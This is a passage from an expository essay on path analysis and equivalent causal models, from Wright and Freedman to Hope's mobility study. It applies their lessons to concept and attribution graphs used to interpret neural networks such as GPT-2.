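This argument was weak. In the three-variable example from the first section, X and Y have a correlation of 0.55, but raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by only 0.4. Anyone who plans to intervene on X needs to know the second number, whatever it is called.

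Niles also made a better objection, that Wright had to know the diagram beforehand. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, quote the passage in which Niles calls this the "basic fallacy" of the method. Niles thought nobody could set up in advance a simple diagram that truly showed how several variables act on one another. Every cause has its own causes, so an investigator who included all the important ones, and then all of theirs, would find no logical place to stop short of the whole universe.

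Wright replied in 1923 that he had never claimed to deduce causes from correlations. The method combines correlations with the investigator's existing causal knowledge to produce a number for each arrow. Wright answered Niles's worry about the whole universe only by saying that in practice one can isolate a part of it well enough. Dong points out that Wright gave no reason why this should work, and supplies the modern one. An investigator can ignore the history of the variables at the edge of a diagram if those variables, including the disturbances, are independent of one another. Whether they are independent is a question of fact about each diagram, and in some diagrams they will not be.

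Niles answered that the mathematics seemed sound enough if one accepted the assumptions, but he did not accept them. He had also published examples in which Wright's method seemed to give impossible coefficients. But he had drawn the diagrams for these examples without the arrowheads that the tracing rule needs, and he got the equations wrong.

### Nature as the experimenter

By 1987 social scientists had been using path analysis for two decades, and Freedman asked what would have to be true for one of their coefficients to predict the result of an intervention. He began with a real experiment. An experimenter sets X, and the system responds with

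Y = a + bX + U

where U is like a ticket drawn at random from a box, and the box is the same whatever value of X the experimenter picks. Then b is the average change in Y when the experimenter raises X by one unit.

In most social research nobody sets X, so the investigator has to assume that the data arose as if by experiment, with X drawn from one box, U from another, and Y calculated from the same equation. The investigator then sees X and Y but not U. Freedman calls this the as-if-by-experiment assumption. It separates a causal equation from a regression that only describes a population. Data on X and Y cannot show whether the assumption is true, because both kinds of equation can produce the same data.

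The assumption is most demanding about U. If U stands for all the omitted variables, then intervening on X must leave all of them unchanged, and U must have the same distribution among people with different values of X. Freedman's example of schooling and income fails the second requirement, because people with more schooling tend to come from different family backgrounds than people with less. An investigator can add family background to the diagram, but Freedman then asks about age, sex and ability. The coefficient on schooling may change with each addition, and the data don't show when enough variables have been added.

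Expanding the diagram works if the investigator knows the main variables, their causal order and the form of the equations. Freedman's example of doing this properly is Gauss, who developed least squares to find the asteroid Ceres after astronomers had lost it near the Sun. Gauss knew from Newton's theory which variables mattered and how they were related. He estimated the errors in the measurements and the error from replacing the true equations with linear ones. Then he predicted where Ceres would be, and astronomers found it there. Freedman thought social science had no theory that could reliably supply that kind of specification.

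### Straight lines and standard units

A path coefficient assumes a straight-line relationship, even when the diagram includes every variable. In Freedman's extreme example, X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X². X determines Y completely, but X and −X give the same Y, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 0. A path diagram would have a 0 on the arrow from X to Y, even though raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1.

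The slope can be read as an average effect here, because the rate of change of X² is 2X, which averages 0 over this range. But that average depends on the range as well as the law. If X ran from 0 to 1, the same law would give a fitted slope of 1. For other laws, the fitted slope can differ from the average rate of change. With Y = X³ − 3X/5 on the original range, the fitted slope is again 0, but Y rises from −0.4 to 0.4 between the two ends, so the average rate of change is 0.4.

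Standardising makes a coefficient depend on the population even when the law really is linear. If Y = a + bX + U, the path coefficient is

b × SD(X) / √(b² × var(X) + var(U))

where SD is the standard deviation and var its square. In a later review, *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* (2005), Freedman uses a spring to make the point. A spring gets longer in proportion to the weight hung on it. Say it stretches 2 cm per kilogram, and the errors of measurement have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the weights in the experiment have a standard deviation of 1 kg, the path coefficient is 0.89. With weights that vary a quarter as much, it is 0.45. The spring is the same in both experiments, and someone comparing the path coefficients would think that one spring responded half as strongly as the other.

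Freedman accepted that standardising could sometimes be right. A social law might hold in standard units, in which case the raw coefficients would vary from place to place. Whether the raw or the standardised coefficients stay constant is an empirical question, and an investigator who standardises out of habit assumes the answer without checking it.

The same review describes a study by the statistician Udny Yule of whether giving poor people relief outside the poorhouse created more paupers. Yule regressed the change in pauperism on the change in relief policy, the number of old people and the size of the population. For districts in London, the coefficient on relief policy was 0.755 for the 1870s and 0.324 for the 1880s. A coefficient that falls by more than half in ten years isn't much use for predicting what a new policy would do. Yule seems to have known this, because he asked readers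 in a footnote to replace "due to" with "associated with".

### Hope's comparison of Scotland and the United States

Freedman's main example was Keith Hope's 1984 book comparing schooling and social mobility in Scotland and the United States. The Scottish data were good. They came from a survey that selected boys aged 11 in 1947 by date of birth and followed them until 1964, with complete records for nearly 600 and fewer than 10% lost. Hope used four variables: the boy's IQ, his father's occupation, his secondary education and his own later occupation. Scottish schools sorted pupils into tracks, so education was measured on a seven-point scale of tracks, while the American measure was years of school. To put occupations on a scale, Hope had 12 college students rank them by social standing.

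The diagram has arrows from IQ and father's occupation to education, and from all three to the son's occupation. Hope estimated the direct effect of education on the son's occupation at about 0.47 in both the American and the Scottish data. His estimate of IQ's effect on education was twice that of father's occupation in the American data, and more than four times in the Scottish data. Hope concluded that Scotland was the more meritocratic country.

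Freedman looked for Hope's reasons for believing the diagram and found only a few sentences. To justify the choice of variables, Hope wrote that boys bring cleverness, character and class to the social system, but that the model omitted character because there were no comparable data on it. Hope gave no argument for assuming straight-line relationships, though a fast track might well do more for bright pupils than for others. The diagram also left out everything about the schools except their tracks, although the study was about what schools do.

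An earlier article by Hope used a similar diagram with two more variables, "personality" and "qualifications", and there the direct effect of education on occupation was 0.23 instead of 0.47. Freedman takes the drop as a sign that the result depends on a rather arbitrary specification. But the drop may not mean that 0.47 was wrong. If boys get qualifications by going to school, then qualifications are a mediator, and part of the effect of schooling now runs through them instead of through the direct arrow. If personality affects both schooling and jobs, it is a confounder, and 0.47 was too high. A reader can't tell from the two numbers how much of the drop is due to each variable.

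Freedman did credit Hope with a finding. In both countries, about 70% of the variation in later occupational status remained among boys with the same IQ, father's occupation and education, so neither society resembled a caste system. This finding describes the data and does not depend on the arrows, so most of the objections to the path model do not affect it.

### What the defenders say

In *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, Bollen and Pearl (2012) reject the charge that users of these models try to derive causes from correlations. They say that researchers put the causal content in at the start as assumptions, which the diagram makes visible. They add that a missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, which a newcomer would probably get backwards. An arrow means only that an effect is not zero and leaves open every other value, while a missing arrow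 fixes the effect at exactly zero. A missing curved arrow between two disturbances is an equally strong assumption, because it means that the omitted causes of one variable are uncorrelated with those of the other.

Their example has four variables. If each may affect every other and all the disturbances may be correlated, the diagram has 12 straight arrows and 6 curved ones. It then assumes almost nothing about how the variables are related, so no amount of data is enough to estimate any of the coefficients. Deleting nine of the straight arrows and all the curved ones leaves a chain from the first variable to the fourth. These deletions are what allow an investigator to estimate every remaining coefficient and test the diagram against data.

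Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, says the conclusion should be stated as "If A then C", where A is the set of assumptions and C is the claim. He acknowledges that data can test only a tiny portion of A. His example is a theory that barometer readings cause rain and that the average age in Los Angeles is above 3. Data on ages could refute this theory but don't, and passing that test is no evidence that barometer readings cause rain.

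Freedman and the defenders of path analysis hardly differ on the logic. Freedman wrote in 1987 that path analysis takes a causal theory as input and estimates what interventions would do if the theory were right. Bollen and Pearl quote him among the critics who they think misunderstand the method, but they agree with the 1987 passage they quote, in which he writes that data on the variables in an equation cannot reveal whether the equation is causal.

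Bollen and Pearl disagree with Freedman about how often anyone has good grounds for the causal assumptions. Bollen and Pearl admit that such assumptions are well supported and widely accepted only in a minority of cases, such as the assumption that a later event cannot cause an earlier one. They still think it is worth working out what would follow if the others were true, because repeated tests and later experiments can expose the bad ones. Freedman answers that the investigators he read did little of this testing, and that a claim about what follows from an assumption is worth no more than the reasons for the assumption. He is convincing about Hope's diagram, where those reasons were very thin. That doesn't show that the method is useless where the reasons are better, as they were for Wright's guinea pigs.

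The defenders fully answer the objection that path analysis assumes straight-line relationships. Bollen and Pearl treat the linear equation as a special case of a more general model, in which an arrow from X to Y means only that Y depends on X in some way. A single number can then no longer describe the arrow, because the effect of X may depend on X's starting value and on the values of other variables.

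Another common defence is that every model is an approximation. Freedman replied that the approximations could easily matter in Hope's study, because its conclusions rested on small differences between Scotland and the United States. He also argued that, although false premises can lead to true conclusions, an investigator who doesn't believe the premises can't offer them as a reason to believe the conclusion. Some people say that a model need only beat the next-best alternative. Freedman saw no ground for assuming that path models do, since scholars had compared societies long before path diagrams existed. Others point out that decision-makers find the models useful. Freedman thought this argument was circular, because decision-makers trust the models partly on the word of the academics who use them.

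He also had some evidence from economics, where forecasts from large commercial models can be checked later. These models did badly unless their owners kept revising them by hand, and even then they did no better than forecasters who worked without a model. Different models tended to give similar forecasts but very different estimates of what a change of policy would do, so success at prediction was not a sign that a model's arrows were right.

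"It's only an approximation" is a good defence when someone has measured the error. Gauss did that for the linear equations he used to find Ceres. Hope could not have measured it for Scotland, but researchers studying a neural network usually can measure it.

### What the construction of a network guarantees

Several things that Hope had to assume are known to be true of a network. Activations in one layer depend on earlier layers, not later ones, so within a single run the direction of every arrow is known and there are no loops. Freedman asks why the coefficients in Blau and Duncan's model should be the same for everybody, but a trained network does apply the same weights to every photograph.

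Single units also have no hidden causes to label U, because each unit calculates its activation from numbers that a researcher can print out, by a formula that the researcher can read. A complete diagram of an image classifier ends at the input photograph, so Niles's complaint that a complete diagram would have no logical stopping place does not apply to it.

These guarantees cover only claims about the network. A classifier that predicts deaths from chest scans has no hidden causes inside it, but many hidden causes affect the patients in the hospital. An arrow from "chest drain" to "death" in the classifier's concept graph is therefore no more reliable as a claim about patients than the same arrow would be in a path diagram.

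They also belong to the complete diagram, which includes every unit and is too large for anyone to read. A concept graph has perhaps a few dozen nodes from a network with many thousands of units, and omitting the rest brings back some of the problems of path analysis. Suppose a score is a + h, where a is a named concept and h is an unlabelled unit in the same layer. If h tends to rise by 0.8 when a rises by 1, a regression of the score on a gives a coefficient of 1.8. This is the same mistake as leaving family background out of an equation for income. Researchers can avoid it by ablating a and leaving h alone, which gives the correct answer of 1.

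An omitted node can also switch an effect on and off, and ablation does not help with this. Let the score be relu(*a* + *h* − 1), where *a* and *h* are each either 0 or 1. In a photograph where both are 1, ablating *a* lowers the score from 1 to 0, but where *h* is 0, it changes nothing. Both results are correct, but a graph without *h* has only one edge from *a*, and the number on it depends on how often *h* was 1.

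### Missing edges, errors and frozen attention

A missing arrow is the strongest assumption in a path diagram. Its meaning in a concept graph depends on how the researcher made the graph, and it may not be an assumption at all.

| Kind of graph | What a missing edge means |
| --- | --- |
| Path diagram | The investigator assumes that the direct effect is exactly zero |
| Bottleneck model with a sparse final layer | The weight is exactly zero, so the concept score cannot directly affect the class score |
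| Co-occurrence graph | The two nodes appeared together too seldom to make the cut |
| TCAV | The score did not differ significantly from 0.5, or nobody tested the concept |
| Pruned attribution graph | The edge or one of its nodes mattered too little on this prompt to make the cut, or the method does not calculate such edges |

A missing arrow can be read as "no direct effect" only in the bottleneck model, which is built without that connection. In attribution graphs this reading is usually wrong, because pruning removes most of the nodes along with their edges. Each deleted edge may have had very little effect, but fifty edges that each contributed 0.01 to a score would together have contributed 0.5.

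Attribution graphs also have a counterpart to Wright's disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues draw whatever the learned features fail to reproduce as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. This is harmless on the original prompt, because the errors are known numbers and the sums come out exactly right. Under an intervention, however, error nodes will often violate Freedman's condition that changing X must leave U unchanged. The model calculates its activations from earlier ones, and the part that the features miss also depends on those earlier activations. Suppressing a feature in the real model can therefore change the true error in later layers, while the graph keeps it fixed.

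A graph built with attention frozen leaves out any effect that works by changing attention. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier words the model draws information from at each point. With it held fixed, the graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model drew information from "Dallas". If a feature works mainly by redirecting attention, the graph has no edge for its most important effect. In the terms of path analysis, the graph omits a mediator and any effect that runs through it.

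### Curves and averages inside a network

Almost every network contains functions that cause a problem similar to Freedman's parabola. For example, the score min(1, a) rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a = 3 the derivative is 0, so an edge based on derivatives is 0, and so is the activation times the derivative. A researcher who looked only at derivatives would conclude that the concept has no effect, even though setting a to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

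Some edges don't have this problem. The final layer of a simple bottleneck model is linear, and so is the last step to the class scores in most classifiers, so the derivative there gives the right answer for a change of any size. This isn't guaranteed for earlier layers, but a researcher who suspects a curve can run the network at a = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and plot the scores. Hope could not run this kind of test, because he could not observe the same boy with four different amounts of education.

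The lesson of the spring applies almost unchanged to concept graphs. Suppose a bottleneck model has a weight of 2 from "striped" to "zebra", and a researcher multiplies it by the standard deviation of the concept score to make the edges comparable. If the score is 1 for half the photographs and 0 for the rest, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the edge is 1. In a collection where only a tenth of the photographs have stripes, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the edge is 0.6, even though the network is the same. An average ablation effect changes in the same way. A researcher who compares two networks by their graphs should therefore use the same photographs for both, or the comparison may be as misleading as the one between the two springs.

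### When paths do not add up

Wright's method multiplies the coefficients along each route and adds the products. This works only if the effect along one route does not depend on what happens on another. Dong notes that the guinea-pig diagram already needed this assumption, because it treated heredity as having the same effect in every environment, and later geneticists found that genes and environments can interact.

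Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, show how addition fails with a network of two inputs that computes

d = a + b − ab

One unit, c, handles the product. The network has four paths: each input reaches d directly and also through c. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Liu and colleagues measure the effect of each path by setting the input to that path to 0 while the other paths keep theirs. They do this once with all the other paths working and once with all of them switched off. With a = b = 1, their formulas give these numbers:

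| Path | Effect when all other paths work | Effect when no other path works | Path contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b → c → d | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Neither set of experiments gives effects that add up to the output of 1. The product is 0 whenever either factor is 0, so removing the two paths through c one at a time counts the product twice, and testing each path alone doesn't count it at all. Every entry is a correct causal effect, but the entries can't all go on one diagram for a reader to add up.

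Ablating whole inputs also gives an odd result. With a = b = 1, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. A graph of single ablations would have no edge from either input, even though the output depends only on them. Something similar happens in real language models. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating one attention head often led other heads to compensate, so a head with a large direct contribution could seem to have almost no effect.

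The last column is their own remedy. They start from a baseline input, here a = b = 0, and move in a straight line to the actual input. At each point they multiply the derivatives along the path, and then they take the average:

contribution = (change in the input) × average of (product of the derivatives along the path)

For the path from a through c, the derivative is −b, which goes steadily from 0 to −1, so the average is −0.5. In a linear network the derivatives never change, and the formula becomes Wright's product of coefficients times the change in the input. The contributions add up to the change in the output even when the network is not linear. The formula also handles the flat part of min(1, a). As a goes from 0 to 3, the derivative is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as ablation gives.

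The contributions add up, but the −0.5 is an average of the two results of removing the path, −1 and 0. A reader who takes it as a prediction of either result will be wrong. The contributions also depend on the baseline. Liu and colleagues tried black, grey, white and average images as baselines for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%, and most paths kept their sign, but on a few images nearly all the paths changed sign.

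In the same network, one unit was active on pictures of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The unit had 16,384 paths to that score. Many raised it and many lowered it, and the two groups nearly cancelled. Cancelling does not in itself mean that addition has failed, since it can also happen in an ordinary path diagram with one positive and one negative route. But it means that a tiny number on a concept-to-class edge may hide a great deal of activity, and that a change in the input that affected only some of those paths could change the score substantially.

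To see how much the paths depended on one another, Liu and colleagues took the 100 strongest paths through this unit and measured the effect of removing each one while they set random selections of other units to their baseline values. A path's effect often varied a good deal with the selection, but its calculated contribution was usually close to its average effect. They then removed all the paths that raised a score, all those that lowered it, or all 16,384 paths. In each case the score changed by close to the sum of the removed paths' contributions. So in this network, the calculated contributions predicted the combined effect of large groups of paths well, but they were a poor guide to what a single path would do in a given setting.

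The digit network is small, and its nodes are raw units without names. For GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, the unit-level derivatives between just two layers would take up 2.5 terabytes. Concept graphs have far fewer nodes, so the test requires less computation. A researcher can remove two concepts separately and then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

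## Different diagrams that fit the same data

Investigators usually support a path diagram by showing that it reproduces the correlations in their data. This support is weaker than it looks, because diagrams whose arrows point in different directions can imply exactly the same correlations. Statisticians call such diagrams equivalent models. No amount of data on the same variables can distinguish between them, even with perfect measurements and exactly linear relationships.

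### One set of correlations, three diagrams

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.3 between X and Z. The chain X → Y → Z, with coefficients 0.6 and 0.5, fits these correlations perfectly, because the coefficients along the only route between X and Z multiply to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The reversed chain Z → Y → X and the fork X ← Y → Z, in which Y is a common cause, fit equally well because they give the same product.

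The diagrams' predictions differ once someone intervenes. This table shows the predicted effects when an experimenter raises one variable by one standard deviation. The last row shows a collider, a diagram in which the two arrows meet at Y.

| Diagram | Correlation of X and Z | Raise X: change in Z | Raise Y: change in X | Raise Y: change in Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X → Y → Z | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 |
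| Z → Y → X | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing X will change Z if the chain X → Y → Z is right, but not if either of the next two diagrams is right.

Data can rule out the collider. Wright's tracing rule forbids a route that runs forwards into Y and then backwards out of it, so a collider implies no correlation between X and Z, but the correlation in the data is 0.30. Comparing only cases with the same value of Y removes the correlation between X and Z in the chains and the fork, but in the collider it creates one, which is −0.43 with these coefficients. For example, a car may fail to start because of a flat battery or an empty tank. Even if the two faults are unrelated across all cars, among cars that won't start, the ones with good batteries are more likely to have empty tanks.

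### Rules for finding equivalent models

*Equivalent Models in Covariance Structure Analysis* (Luijben, 1991) defines equivalent models as those that reproduce the same set of covariance matrices. (A covariance is a correlation before the variables are standardised.) To be equivalent, two diagrams must therefore match on every possible dataset, not just on one.

Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two diagrams with no loops and with independent disturbances are equivalent if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that have no arrow between them. The chains and the fork meet both conditions, since each connects X with Y and Y with Z and none has a collider.

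A shielded collider, in which an arrow also joins the two causes, does not help determine the direction of the arrows. In the three-variable example from the first section, Z affects X with a coefficient of 0.5, and X and Z affect Y with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. Because an arrow joins Z and X, the arrow from X to Y can be reversed without changing the three correlations. The new diagram has coefficients of 0.5 from Z to Y, 0.4 from Y to X and 0.3 from Z to X. Raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by 0.4 standard deviations in the original diagram but has no effect on Y in the new one.

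Structural equation models often use curved arrows between disturbances to represent unknown common causes. The test doesn't cover these arrows, but the Lee–Hershberger replacing rule does. It concerns an arrow from X to Y in a model where the disturbances of X and Y have no other connections. If Y's other causes include all the causes of X, the investigator can replace the arrow with a curved one between the two disturbances. If X and Y have exactly the same other causes, the investigator can also reverse the arrow. The rule works because the shared causes leave one correlation between X and Y unexplained, and an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause can account for it.

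In the chain X → Y → Z, the rule allows reversing the arrow between X and Y because neither has any other cause. This produces the fork X ← Y → Z. The rule then allows reversing the arrow between Y and Z for the same reason, which produces the chain Z → Y → X. But it does not allow reversing the arrow from Y to Z in the original chain, because Y has a cause, X, that Z lacks. That reversal would create the collider X → Y ← Z.

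### Equivalent models in published research

MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues (1993), in *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*, looked for equivalents of the models in 53 published applications and routinely found them, often in large numbers. Most equivalents of a large model may be implausible, so the researchers also studied three of the applications closely and found alternatives that were plausible explanations of the data.

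Researchers almost never told readers that other diagrams would fit their data equally well. *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) reviewed 72 articles published between 1977 and 1987 in four journals of personality and social psychology. Only one mentioned a specific equivalent model. Yet 29 used phrases implying that they had established causal relations, including 11 of the 44 that had measured all their variables at one time. The problem extended beyond psychology and the 1980s. *The Presence of Equivalent Models in Strategic Management Research* (Henley, Shook and Peterson, 2006) examined 109 studies of business strategy and found equivalent models to be a cause for concern in most.

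One of Breckler's cases shows how much can depend on the choice of diagram. In 1979 Bagozzi and Burnkrant split people's attitudes into feelings and beliefs and drew an arrow from each to behaviour. From coefficients of 0.65 for feelings and 0.23 for beliefs, they concluded that feelings had three times as much impact. Breckler reversed both arrows, so that behaviour affects feelings and beliefs. This diagram fits exactly as well, and it matches an existing psychological theory that people work out their own attitudes partly from what they have done. A third diagram, in which feelings, beliefs and behaviour are simply three correlated parts of an attitude, also fits exactly as well.

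Breckler counted at least 26 diagrams equivalent to the original. Each of the three pairs of variables can have an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other or a curved arrow, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams including the original. Breckler suggested preferring the alternatives as more parsimonious, because the original's coefficient of 0.23 was not reliably different from zero, while all the relations in the alternatives were. This reason is doubtful, because an investigator could delete the unreliable arrow, which would make the original the simplest of the three diagrams.

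### What can separate equivalent models

Bullock, Harlow and Mulaik (1994), in *Causation Issues in Structural Equation Modeling Research*, trace much of the controversy over these models to the question of how certain their causal conclusions can be. Different diagrams can fit the same correlations, which limits the causal claims that correlations alone can support, but investigators usually have other information.

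Time order is the most common kind of information used to choose between equivalent diagrams. If X happens before Y and Y before Z, only one of the three equivalent diagrams fits, the chain X → Y → Z. This requires knowing when things happened, but investigators often know only when someone measured them. Malamuth (1983) measured attitudes that favour violence several days before measuring aggression against women. Breckler found at least 26 equivalents for this model as well, and the delay did not rule out most of them, because the recorded attitudes may have resulted from years of earlier aggression. Malamuth wanted to predict aggression, which does not require knowing whether the attitudes or the aggression came first.

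Knowing the time order also doesn't rule out hidden common causes. Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, gives a medical example with invented but realistic numbers. In it, 100 in every 100,000 women get cervical cancer, but only 80 in 100,000 among those who have never had herpes or chlamydia. These rates fit two explanations, which predict different results from eliminating the two infections. If the infections cause the cancer, the overall rate should fall to 80. If they only indicate exposure to the papilloma virus, as prevailing medical opinion held, the rate would stay at about 100.

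A single experiment on Y can separate all three equivalent diagrams in the table of three-variable diagrams. Only Z changes in one, only X changes in another, and both change in the fork. Social scientists often can't do the experiment, so they rely on prior theory. Prior theory can be good evidence, as it was when Wright drew arrows from genes to coats, but it helps less when either direction is plausible. Yule assumed that relief outside the poorhouse created paupers. Freedman finds it equally tenable that a district flooded with paupers could not build poorhouses fast enough and had to give relief outside them.

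Researchers who study neural networks have better access to all of this. The order of the layers gives the direction of any arrow between features in different layers, and anyone who draws a concept graph from correlations and ignores that order discards information that Hope lacked. Two features in different layers may still be correlated only because both depend on something earlier. Researchers can test for that by ablating the earlier of the two features and checking whether the later one changes. Experiments don't remove every ambiguity, since different circuits can fit the results of the same interventions.

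### Models that fit any data

The three-variable diagram from the first section fits any data, because it has as many coefficients as there are correlations to explain. Statisticians call such a model saturated.

Freedman explains that an investigator can make a saturated model by putting the variables in any order, regressing each one on those before it, and drawing an arrow for every coefficient. The result reproduces the correlations exactly. Four variables have 24 possible orders, which give 24 such diagrams, not counting those with hidden causes. In Freedman's example, every pair among four variables X, Y, Z and W has a correlation of 0.75. In the order X, Y, Z, W, the coefficient into Y is 3/4, the two into Z are 3/7 each, and the three into W are 3/10 each. In the opposite order, the same numbers appear with all the arrows reversed. A single hidden cause of all four variables can also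 produce these correlations, with no arrows among the variables themselves.

Hope's model of schooling and occupation is saturated, meaning it has as many parameters as correlations to fit, so it would have fitted shuffled data just as well. Its four variables have six correlations, and the six parameters are two arrows into education, three into the son's occupation, and the correlation between IQ and father's occupation.

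The replacing rule applies to the arrow Hope cared most about, from education to the son's occupation, because the two share all their other causes. Reversing the arrow would be absurd, since a man's job at 28 can't affect the school he attended at 12. But replacing it with a curved arrow gives a plausible diagram, in which schooling has no effect on occupation and some unmeasured quality of the boys helps them at school and again at work. That quality could be character, which Hope mentioned but left out of the model. This diagram fits the data as well as the one in which schooling has a direct effect of 0.47.

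### A weight for every subset of concepts

Saturation also occurs in concept graphs, in one case by design. Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, explain a network's output on one input with a graph that has a node for each combination of the input's parts. Take n parts, such as the words of a sentence or the regions of an image, and treat each as a concept that a researcher can mask. There are 2ⁿ ways to mask some and leave others, and the researcher runs the network on all of them. If v(T) is the output when only the concepts in T remain, the weight of a subset S is

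w(S) = sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of concepts in S. To recover the output for any masked input, the reader adds up the weights of all the subsets that remain intact.

Suppose there are two concepts, a and b, and the output is 0 when neither is present and 1 when either or both are present.

| Concepts left in | Output | Weight of that subset |
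| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

These are the weights in the formula a + b − ab, which Liu and colleagues used to show how path effects can fail to add up. The graph reproduces all four outputs, but its four weights can reproduce any four numbers, including the outputs of an untrained network or a table of random numbers. The same is true for any n.

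Ren, Li and colleagues prove this perfect fit as a theorem and don't present it as a discovery about particular networks. Their empirical finding is sparsity, meaning that in trained networks most of the weights are close to zero and a small number of subsets reproduce the outputs well. This is a good reply because sparsity is a property of the network and isn't guaranteed by the theorem. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and a random table of 1,024 outputs would need nearly all of them, whereas a trained network might need only 30.

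How sparse a graph looks also depends on what its nodes are allowed to stand for. If the example had ten concepts and the output were 1 whenever at least one was present, the rule would be very simple, but the formula would give each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets a weight of 1 or −1. A graph with a node for "at least one of these ten" would need only one weight. Both graphs would predict every masked output correctly, because the outputs come from real experiments on the network. These perfect predictions do not support the idea that the network has a separate part for each weighted subset, such as one that detects a and b together and subtracts 1.

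### Letting a computer choose the arrows

The examples so far began with a person drawing a diagram, but in practice investigators often redraw the diagram until it fits the data. In 28 of the 72 articles that Breckler reviewed, the investigators modified their initial model, and in 23 of those they appear to have done so purely on the basis of the data. In one study the original model failed the test of fit, and the investigators added 37 correlations among the measurement errors to get a version that passed. Only two of the 28 articles include a check of a modified model on new data.

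In 1993, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proposed searching systematically for diagrams that fit the data, using a program called TETRAD. One of its methods starts by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes the connection between two variables if their correlation vanishes when some of the others are held fixed. Then it looks for unshielded colliders, which leave a distinctive pattern in the data, and draws their arrows. Finally, it adds any other arrows whose reversal would create a new collider or a loop. With correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30, the method deletes the connection between X and Z because their correlation vanishes when Y is held fixed. It finds no collider, so it leaves the other two connections without arrowheads unless the user supplies more information.

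Such a search assumes faithfulness, which means that when two variables are unrelated, it is because there is no arrow between them, not because effects happen to cancel. Freedman built a case where this assumption fails. X and Z are unrelated, and each has a correlation of about 0.58 with Y. A collider produces this pattern, so the search draws X → Y ← Z. But Freedman generated the same data by letting Y affect X and Z, which alone would give X and Z a correlation of 1/3. Hidden influences that push X and Z in opposite directions contribute −1/3, bringing the correlation to zero.

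Defenders reply that if the coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. Freedman calls this a matter of taste, because nobody has shown that coefficients in social science arise that way. He also argues that finite data can't distinguish an exact zero from a very small number, and that even a very small number may invalidate the inference. For instance, suppose the correlation between X and Z in the three-variable example is 0.30001 instead of 0.30. Then one hidden variable U can account for all three correlations, with coefficients of about 0.6 to X, 0.99998 to Y and 0.5 to Z. In that diagram Y is an almost perfect copy of U, but changing Y has no effect on Z.

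A hidden near-copy of a variable is an ordinary possibility in a neural network, though it sounds contrived in a study of people. A named feature may closely track something else that the later layers actually use. Cancellation is also more plausible in a network, as the nearly cancelling paths in Liu and colleagues' digit network showed. Training adjusts the weights together to produce certain outputs, so there is no reason to treat them as independent random draws.

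In a comment included in Freedman's article, Pearl agreed that such searches come with "only limited guarantees", but suggested running them on data from slightly different conditions. An accidental cancellation should disappear when the coefficients change a little, while a missing arrow stays missing. He added that if some hidden equation ties the coefficients together, the model is useless for predicting interventions anyway, because nobody can change one coefficient without changing others. Varying the conditions is a sensible research strategy. It is easy to do with networks, which researchers can run on as many kinds of input as they like, but it does not help justify a graph that someone has already drawn from a single dataset.

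Freedman's most telling evidence came from running TETRAD on real data. One example was the Armed Forces Qualification Test, whose score is a fixed weighted sum of scores on a few subtests, so the true arrows are known. From the results of 6,224 people on seven subtests, the program correctly identified the three that were components, but its user had specified that the overall score did not cause the subtests. Without that constraint, it drew the arrows backwards, from the total to its parts. Even with the constraint, the full output showed four subtests causing one another in a circle, which the method was supposed to exclude. In a survey of 1,766 American women, the program drew race and religion as causes of the region where a woman grew up.

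Freedman also says that ordinary regression solved the test problem just as well, which slightly overstates how well regression did. It gave two of the wrong subtests coefficients that were clearly different from zero, and Freedman dismissed them because they were negative and test designers avoid negative coefficients. TETRAD got its result without using that knowledge. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines also ran simulations in which the computer generated data from a path model, and the search usually recovered the model. Freedman accepts those results but points out that the simulations build in the assumptions that are in doubt. Overall, he concludes that whether the program's arrows represent causes or associations depends on which the user assumes the underlying arrows represent.

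### A causal graph of features in GPT-2

In March 2026, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, applied automated search to the inside of a language model. They ran 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks through GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and averaged the activations in layer 12 over the words of each question. An SAE turned each average into 256 features, of which exactly 13 were active. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and looked for a table of weights W such that

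C ≈ CW

where C holds the activations, with one row per question and one column per feature. Each feature is thus a weighted sum of the others. The search minimises the squared error plus penalties for large weights and for loops. The graphs it found have between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6% of the possible number.

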